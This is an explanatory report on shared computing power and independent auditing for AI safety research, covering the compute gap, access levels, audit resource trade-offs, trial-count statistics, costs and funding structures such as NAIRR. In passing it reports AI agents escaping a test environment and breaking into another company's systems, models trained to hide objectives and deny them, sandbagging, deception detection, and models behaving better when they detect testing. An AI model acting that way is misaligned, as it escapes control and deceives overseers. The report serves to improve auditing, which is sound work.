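# Shared computing power and independent auditing for AI safety research: how to set them up and judge them

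## What shared compute and independent audits are, and why outside researchers lack both

AI safety research studies how AI systems fail, deceive people or cause harm, and how to prevent this. Much of this work requires resources that a few large companies control, namely the processing power to train and run strong models and access to the companies' private models and records. Shared compute is a pool of processing power that many researchers use and none of them could afford alone, such as a national supercomputer that takes applications. In an independent audit, an outside body checks an AI company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information where necessary.

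Universities once built most of the systems they studied. Academia produced the largest number of notable machine-learning models each year until 2014, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025 and one from academia. That count comes from a hand-picked list, but the shift toward industry is clear enough. Academic researchers now mostly study systems that someone else built and that they can examine only in part.

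### Compute and how to count it

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) defines compute as the services, hardware and infrastructure needed to perform computational operations. In AI, the word usually means specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a week use 1,344 GPU-hours. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that training is the most compute-intensive part of building a model. The total FLOP used in a training run is a common measure of the model's scale.

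FLOP can be converted into GPU-hours. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, far below the scale of the strongest models, takes about 7,000 GPU-hours, or ten weeks on four GPUs.

Companies use many kinds of chip, which makes their computing power hard to compare. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), it divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figure describes peak capacity, and real output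 is lower.

A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are at or near the strongest in existence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as companies that train or significantly extend general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition includes OpenAI, but not a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model.

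### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. If a developer states that a training run used a certain number of FLOP, an outsider can verify the number against the computer logs. Evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model fifty hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An audit can include both, but it also needs a standard and enough non-public evidence to judge the company against that standard. To determine whether a developer followed its own release policy, an auditor might read internal decision records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express the difference.

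The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to ask people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of that work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release the models.

How much an outsider can learn depends on the kind of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

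- With black-box access a tester can send inputs and see only outputs, for example to find out whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or lets the tester train the model further on chosen data.
- White-box access opens up the internal workings, including the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. A tester can search them for a pattern that accompanies lying, even when the reply itself looks honest.

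Deeper access to a model can change what an audit finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. But developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities alone.

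### The size of the gap

In December 2024, Klyman and colleagues estimated that companies have over 1,000 times as much compute as universities. In one of their examples, Princeton announced the purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000.

Both sides have since bought a lot of computing power. The company figures in the table, with 90 per cent confidence ranges, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Nagar and Eaves calculated the figure for the US government's pilot of a national AI research resource. The university figures come from Yarbrough's *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (2026) and Texas A&M University System's *Texas A&M System Home to Nation's Fastest University Supercomputer*. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites the survey result in the last row.

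| Holder | Date | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1,743,000 H100-equivalents (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| SpaceXAI | End of 2025 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |
| US national AI research resource pilot | August 2025 | Roughly 5,000 H100s |
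| Texas Advanced Computing Center, University of Texas at Austin | November 2026 | Nearly 5,500 GPUs, 4,000 of them in the new Horizon machine |
| Texas A&M's VISION machine | June 2026 | 760 H200 GPUs |
| Typical academic AI researcher | 2024 | About four GPUs at a time |

The 2024 estimate is now too low for Texas A&M and too high for the University of Texas at Austin, which has more GPUs than any other US university. OpenAI has about 2,300 times the compute of Texas A&M's VISION, whose H200 chips match the H100 in arithmetic speed. It has about 320 times as much as the Austin centre if every chip counts equally, or about 150 times if each Horizon chip does the work of two and a half H100s. OpenAI spends roughly half its compute on serving users, so on the lower figure its research side has perhaps 75 times what the Austin centre has.

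That last number makes universities look better equipped than they are, because it compares a centre in November 2026 with a company eleven months earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Safety researchers also have to compete for time on Horizon with astronomers, earthquake scientists and medical researchers across the country. Most academics have access to far less computing power than Horizon provides. In the survey behind the table's last row, 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing.

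The gap has also widened over the longer term. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while that of the leading government and academic systems grew 1.9-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

### Which safety research needs a large machine

More compute does not reliably produce better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and found that more compute was associated with more citations. But well-funded groups have other advantages that could also explain this. A later study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), reached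 the conclusion in its title. A facility's planners would do better to start from the experiments its users want to run.

Experiments that train language models are among the most compute-intensive. To learn whether a training method makes a model deceptive, a researcher trains several versions that differ in one respect and compares them. Ten versions at 7,000 GPU-hours each would occupy four GPUs for two years, or 400 GPUs for a week. The University of Texas at Austin has reserved more than 1,000 GPUs for campus work that needs hundreds in parallel, according to UT News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025). The size of the models affects the compute needed more than their number does. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 models for one test of auditing methods, but these were small classifiers with five inputs each and needed little compute.

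Research on the internals of a large model needs enough chips to hold the whole model in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts), a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two, and the four that a typical academic has are enough. A model with a trillion parameters, which Stanford HAI finds is about the top of the range of reported sizes, needs 25 H100s just to hold it. Studying the model once it is loaded can take little extra compute. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors with at most 30,000 parameters on the internals of four language models, the largest of which had 72 billion.

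Long agent tests use compute differently, because the expense comes from running the model for hours. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, calling software tools and acting on the results. If a test has 100 tasks of eight hours each, and the tester repeats each one ten times because results vary, the agent runs for 8,000 hours. A mistake in the test means paying for those hours again.

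Much useful work needs almost no compute, including theory, test design and short question-and-answer evaluations. Much of auditing also needs almost none. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance records, security practices and how a company makes safety decisions, which requires documents and interviews.

### Why a one-off grant falls short

A single grant is a poor way to pay for a shared machine or an auditor, though it suits an experiment with a fixed end, because both the machine and the auditor have to keep operating after the grant runs out.

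AI hardware becomes outdated quickly. The H100 was the best chip of its kind when Klyman and colleagues wrote in December 2024. By January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Texas A&M spent $45 million on VISION, which ranked as the fastest US university supercomputer in June 2026. Five months later, Horizon scored nearly four times as high on the same benchmark. VISION is still as useful for small models as it was, but Allen and Taufer cite a doubling time of roughly five months for the training compute of notable models. At that pace, training compute grows about 150-fold over a three-year grant, while the machine stays the same. Someone must also keep paying for repairs and electricity.

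Staff are harder to replace than chips. Klyman and colleagues compared the average US computer science professor's pay of $113,000 with $335,000 for a research scientist at a company such as Meta, and found that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020. The movement towards industry may have reversed since then. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates took academic jobs. Even so, a facility with two years of funding can offer an engineer only a two-year post.

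Auditors struggle to keep up because the AI systems they study keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want new releases and serious incidents to prompt fresh reviews. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025, about one every 19 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of two Claude models got a week. Not every release will need a full review, but an auditor who spent 20 business days on each OpenAI model would have to start the next review before finishing the last.

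Renewal is uncertain too. According to Allen and Taufer, the US National Science Foundation made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, and its funding rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Its award for ACCESS, the programme researchers across the country use to apply for time on shared machines, ends in 2027. Philanthropic money for compute can be small by comparison. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a $600,000 grant for its compute budget in July 2026, which would buy about ten GPUs at VISION's cost per chip. However, short grants let a funder drop a facility that performs badly, and any longer commitment needs another way to do that.

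### Why each is of little use without the other

An auditor without compute has to get it from the company under audit. METR is funded by donations, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and the tokens it uses for evaluations (tokens are the units of text companies use to measure usage). METR discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, and nothing here suggests that free tokens have biased its findings. The company can still limit the work, however, because fewer tokens mean fewer repeat runs. A company that hosts the tests may also be able to watch them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have enough compute to repeat their tests, and test environments where the company can neither observe nor influence the auditors' work.

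Researchers who have compute still need access to the models. A university with 5,500 GPUs cannot load a closed model onto them, because the developer keeps the weights. It can study open-weight models, which anyone may download, and develop tests on them, but it cannot know whether the results hold for a closed model until someone tests one. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code, and Stanford HAI considers this a limit on outsiders' ability to check safety claims.

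Goyal and colleagues found that extra data or compute can sometimes make up for limited access, depending on the task. They also describe a case where neither could have done so. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, set in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

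An auditor with its own cluster still depends partly on the developer's hardware. White-box tests of a closed model generally run on the developer's servers, because the weights stay there. The auditor can use its own machines to build the tests and analyse the results, but its agreement with the developer must set how much of the developer's compute it may use.

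## Working out how much access, data and compute an audit needs

An auditor negotiating with a developer has to say how much access, data and computing power the audit will need. Developers resist requests for deep access because it can expose trade secrets, and every extra test costs money. But an auditor who asks for too little may report no problems in a model that wasn't examined properly. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues published a way to measure which resource limits a given kind of audit, and whether more of another resource can make up for the shortage. For tests that look for rare failures, an auditor can calculate the number of trials with a simple statistical rule, then use current prices to work out the budget.

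### A method for comparing resources

The method has seven steps.

1. Choose what the audit should find out, for example whether a language model's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's success, such as how well the auditor separates lies from honest replies.
3. Design a detector, which Goyal and colleagues call a probe. Theirs are small neural networks that take in whatever the auditor can observe and produce an answer. They learn from cases where the researchers know the truth, and the researchers keep other cases back for testing.
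4. List the resources and decide which amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test a detector for every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other detector designs and keep the best score for each combination. Otherwise a badly designed detector could look like a shortage of resources.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that reach the same score.

A level curve joins the combinations of access, data and compute that give an audit the same score, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. When Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on a Mistral model, their detector scored 0.883 with 3,000 transcripts and the model's word probabilities. It scored 0.884 with 180 transcripts when it also had the activations of one hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the model's processing. These two combinations lie on almost the same level curve, so at that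 score access to the layer replaced about 2,800 transcripts. On a Qwen model, the detector scored 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, and 0.983 with 100 transcripts and the layer, so even the most data tested could not replace the layer. Where a level curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

These steps require a researcher who has every level of access and knows the true answers, so they can help plan an audit but cannot replace one. A university could run them on open-weight models and use the results to plan the audit of a closed model, assuming the two behave alike. The detectors behind the main results took about 3,700 GPU-hours, mostly on workstation chips, which is about five and a half weeks on four GPUs. Each score is a minimum, because someone may find a detector that does better with the same resources.

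### What the three tests found

Goyal and colleagues first estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive answer. If a model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from the other, the gap is 0.15. The detectors had 500 to 200,000 parameters and used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. With detectors of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger detectors reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access probably helped little because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

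Larger detectors did better partly because of how the test was designed. With 100 queries, the detector had 5,450 inputs, and the smallest detectors had only one neuron per layer to process them. A real auditor could subtract one group's average from the other's, which takes almost no computing power. The precision of the result then depends on the number of queries. If the model approves about half of each group, 50 queries per group give a standard error of 0.10 for the difference, and 5,000 per group reduce it to 0.01.

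A developer could cheat on an audit by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, if the auditor submits an applicant whom the model rejects, the developer might return the answer for a similar applicant whom it accepts. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing each substitute input so that the model's prediction flipped while its confidence stayed about the same.

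They scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.00 is perfect.

Detectors that saw only the classifier's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. Adding the classifier's raw output score raised this by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With full access, the average score was roughly 0.69. This average covers all amounts of data and detector sizes, including runs with a single query per model, where detection barely worked. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries.

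How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the test, the substitute was just the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The model's predictions for such inputs usually had low confidence, so the auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the raw output score alone.

The third test, on detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector receives the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest detectors. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

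| Access | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scores 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer scores 0.92. An auditor with both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer scores 0.98. The 0.90 score uses word probabilities, which many auditors do not get. With the reply text alone, the score is 0.86. Access to more layers adds little, and a detector 25 times larger adds at most 0.035.

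These scores fell sharply when Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models deliberately picked wrong answers to questions about weapons, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47. For detectors that used hidden layers, training on more transcripts of the original kind lowered scores on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the model's internals. If so, the table overstates how much access to hidden layers helps to catch a model that lies without instructions. An auditor would probably do better to collect many kinds of lie than more examples of one kind, although the study did not test this.

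In all three tests, "compute" means the size of the auditor's detector. An auditor may still need many GPUs even though detector size matters little for catching lies, because running the model under audit can take far more computing power than running the detector. Two of the tests used classifiers with only five inputs, and the third used a public set of labelled lies from open models. The finding that outputs matter most for averages and internals matter most for deception is more likely to carry over to a frontier model than the exact trade-offs between access, data and compute.

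### Whether an auditor needs to see inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can guarantee that there are none without further assumptions. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can use gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, to search systematically for inputs that break the safeguards. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples to find out whether harmful abilities remain despite its safety training.

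Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect replies and look for flattery. An auditor with white-box access can also test whether any classifier can tell from the model's internals if a user is conservative or liberal. If none can, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to users' politics.

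"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also calls for auditors to have outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. This access would help most with questions that no experiment on the finished model can settle, such as whether the developer ignored a warning.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Such access lets the auditor test the actual system, works for any type of model and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. The paper's position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since both accept that some audits need more access. Goyal and colleagues tried to quantify how much more, which both papers leave open.

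Experiments with planted problems give mixed support for giving auditors access to a model's internals. In the hidden-objective exercise described earlier, the winning team had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result does not show which of the two led to its success.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison using 56 versions of an open model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version with different tools and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many passages of plain text for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without access to the target's internals. None of the white-box tools, which use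 those internals, did as well, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that, as Sheshadri and colleagues found, the agent sometimes neglected a tool or could not tell useful evidence from noise. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent or a human expert might get more out of the same access. White-box tools did help with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Human auditors can struggle too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that a team looking for models that hid their abilities judged one of five correctly with access to internals, and two of five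 once it could also train the models.

An auditor should request the access needed for a particular technique that has worked on a similar problem. Some useful requests are modest, such as asking to have the model continue plain text, which goes beyond an ordinary chat interface but doesn't reveal the weights. For work on internals, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors send their programs to the developer's servers and receive the results without being able to copy the model. That would have been enough for all three of Goyal and colleagues' tests, which needed outputs and activations but not a copy of the weights.

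### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Many safety claims concern rare failures, such as an agent deleting a user's files. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

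According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. Ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. At 99 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 4.6/*n*, so ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 trials. The largest of the eight well-known safety test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for common failures but far too few for rare ones.

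A good model can still fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the target, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. With exactly one failure, it takes about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The audit plan should say in advance what the auditor will do if a failure occurs, because an auditor who keeps adding trials until the result looks good can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

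An audit that finds no failures also doesn't show how far the true failure rate is below the limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the lower bound on the rate stays at zero when no failures appear. A model that never fails and one that fails once in 50,000 trials will often produce the same result.

### What the trials cost

Running 30,000 trials costs $300,000 if each trial uses 1 million tokens and the price is $10 per million tokens. Both the token count and the price vary widely. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a test of whether a shopping agent refuses an improper request took about 40,000 tokens. In *RoboARC* (2026), where agents solve physical puzzles with robots, the median trial took 21 million tokens with Claude Opus 5.5, 25 million with GPT-6 Astra and about 113 million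 with Kimi 3.1 Pro in one of the two test settings.

Prices depend on the kind of token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's rate table lists $1 for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much in every category. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for reading cached input.

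The next table shows the cost of 30,000 trials. The last three columns assume that 80 per cent of the tokens are cached input, 15 per cent new input and 5 per cent output. A million tokens then cost $4.80 with GPT-6 Astra, $3.36 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.96 with GPT-6 Sol.

| Tokens per trial | At $10 per million | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $12,000 | $5,800 | $4,000 | $1,200 |
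| 1 million | $300,000 | $144,000 | $101,000 | $29,000 |
| 25 million | $7.5 million | $3.6 million | $2.5 million | $720,000 |

Every figure would be a tenth as large if the audit had to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 instead. The mix of tokens affects the cost almost as much as the choice of model. With no caching and 20 per cent output, the million-token trials on GPT-6 Astra would cost $540,000. In long tasks the model rereads the same text many times, so the cached share may be higher than the table assumes. At 95 per cent cached, 4 per cent new input and 1 per cent output, the 25-million-token trials on the same model would cost $1.4 million. Auditors can measure the real mix by running a few dozen pilot trials on the model under audit before agreeing a budget.

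An audit's budget also has to cover any other models used in the tests. In the shopping tests, a second model played the customer and another judged the result. Together, these two used 347,000 tokens per trial, on top of the agent's 417,000, and cost $0.59 per trial, or about $17,700 over 30,000 trials. If the auditor can run an open-weight model on a public machine, there is no charge per token, but the model uses GPU-hours instead.

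An audit can run out of time before it runs out of money. The 3,761 runs in *RoboARC* took 11,094 hours, or almost three hours each. At that rate, 30,000 runs, done 100 at a time, would take 37 days.

Access to a model's internals can replace some of these trials. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations to make harmful replies more common. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful reply. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

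On the $300,000 budget, a saving of that size would come to $270,000 or more, which an auditor could cite when negotiating access. But Angell and colleagues measured the risk of a harmful reply to one prompt at a time, on open models with at most about 14 billion parameters. The saving may not hold for long agent tasks or for frontier models.

### What breaks the calculation

**Dependent trials.** Auditors often write a few hundred scenarios and produce many variants of each. A model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too, so the extra trials add less evidence than their number suggests. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the auditor needs about 57,000 trials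 and the budget rises from $300,000 to $570,000. With 25 variants, the divisor is 3.4 and the cost is just over $1 million. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate for rare failures, but it is certain that correlation increases the number of trials needed, and that a new scenario therefore adds more evidence than another variant of an existing one.

**Missed failures.** The formula assumes that the judge, whether a person or a model, detects every failure. If the judge detects only half, the auditor needs twice as many trials. Checking the judge against a sample of expert-labelled cases costs far less than running another 30,000 trials.

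A clean result covers only the kind of input that the auditor tried, which may be unrealistic. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real ones. This comparison covers ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the tests. Wording also matters, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rephrasing of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

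Taking only one reply to each prompt also hides some of the risk. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took one reply to each, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they took 10,000 replies to each, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. An auditor has to decide whether the claim is about the average user, who asks once, or an attacker who can keep asking.

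A model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation will fail less often in tests than in real use. Running more trials doesn't correct this difference; it only makes the estimate of the test failure rate more precise. The auditor then needs other evidence, such as records of real use or a search of the model's internals for signs that it recognised the test.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, a model that is known to have the problem. If the auditor's methods regularly expose the problem in that model, a clean result on the audited model is stronger evidence that the problem is absent. In one of Kaur's worked examples, a team of testers detects 90 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One attempt by that team that finds no problem is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean replies to fixed prompts, if the replies are used to distinguish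 a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. The percentages are illustrative, and a whole attempt counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. A positive control can also mislead, because a model that hides its behaviour during tests may be harder to expose than the control was.

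## Choosing a legal and funding form that lasts longer than a grant

An organization that runs a shared computer or conducts audits needs a legal form before it can own machines, employ people or sign contracts. The form also determines who can cut off its funding. The table gives the usual terms of six forms, though a particular agreement can change any of them.

| Form | Who owns the hardware | Who decides | How long the money lasts | How members leave | How it tends to fail |
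|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Usually the university that receives the grant | The lead researcher | Two to five years | It has no members | The money ends or the funder cancels it |
| Cooperative agreement | The recipient or outside partners | The funder and the recipient together | Often five years, subject to yearly budgets | Partners stop contributing | Budget cuts, or partners who lose interest |
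| University consortium | Its own corporation or the host university | A board of members and funders | As long as the members' pledges | By notice, normally without a refund | Running costs outgrow the pledges |
| Jointly owned public undertaking | The undertaking, alone or with member states | A board with a seat for each state | Until the end date in its founding law | By notice, with past commitments still binding | States do not commit money in time |
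| Government institute | The state | A minister or agency head | One budget or spending review | It has no outside members | A new government closes it or changes its aims |
| Treaty body | The organisation itself | A council of member states | No fixed end | By formal withdrawal from the treaty | Slow decisions and cost overruns |

Project grants are quick to set up and easy to end. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began terminating grants in bulk, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The Department of Government Efficiency had judged the grants too focused on diversity. Some of the cancelled grants funded work on deepfake detection.

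A government institute, such as a national AI safety institute, does not have to raise money from members, but an election can change its purpose. Governments can also pay for national machines directly, as the UK does with its AI Research Resource. A treaty body is harder to create and much harder to abolish. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has operated under a treaty since 1954, and it kept running after Spain left in 1969 and until Spain rejoined in 1983.

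### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) operates under a cooperative agreement and uses hardware that others own. Under a cooperative agreement, a US agency stays involved in running the work it funds, unlike with an ordinary grant.

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, with 14 other federal agencies and 28 partners from outside government. The partners, which include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, contribute computing time, data, models and software rather than cash. Researchers apply for an allocation, a fixed amount of time on a shared computer.

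NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run the permanent service, reports that the pilot reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total a year later at about 900. The pilot therefore added about 42 a month over that year, up from 22 a month at first. If the first 400 had equally shared the roughly 5,000 H100s that Nagar and Eaves counted in August 2025, each would have had about 12, which is three times what a typical academic AI researcher has but far too few to train a large model.

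The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF kept it running. In September 2026, NSF awarded a five-year, $35 million cooperative agreement to the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego. The San Diego center runs the new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin.

The award comes to $7 million a year and pays for a national website, user support, training, and coordination among the owners of the computers and datasets. None of it buys computing power for researchers. NSF's terms bar the Operations Center from acquiring or operating the hardware that researchers use, doing its own research, or running the competitions that decide which resources join NAIRR. At an assumed $200,000 per post, including overheads, the award would employ about 35 people.

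Even if NSF had allowed the center to spend everything on hardware, $35 million would have bought about 590 chips at the price per chip of Texas A&M's VISION machine. Coordination is a sensible use of a sum this size because it lets researchers use one application to request time on machines that belong to many owners. But a planner copying NAIRR would need to budget for the computers separately.

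NAIRR's supply of computing power still depends on the goodwill of companies and of agencies other than NSF, because the agreement binds only NSF and the San Diego center. If a company withdraws its cloud computing, the Operations Center has no money to replace it. The award doesn't oblige the host university to make up a shortfall either, because NSF barred applicants from pledging their own funds in their proposals. Some of the hardware has more secure funding. The Austin center leads a separate NSF-funded computing facility, which its director expects to supply NAIRR users with large-scale computing.

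The agreement also depends on Congress, which normally funds NSF one year at a time. The Operations Center needs that funding to be renewed every year until 2031. When NSF announced the award on 1 September 2026, its budget ran only until the end of that month, as the University of Colorado's *Federal Government Update* (2026) had noted in February. Congress had rejected the steep research cuts that President Trump requested for that budget year, according to Science Societies' *Research funding holds steady*.

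NSF will review the center after 24 months, around September 2028, and the result will influence how much it pays the center over the remaining three years. If the center performs well, NSF can grant it another five-year award, again subject to the agency's priorities and available funds. An engineer who joins in 2026 can therefore count on about two years of funding, rather than the award's full five years.

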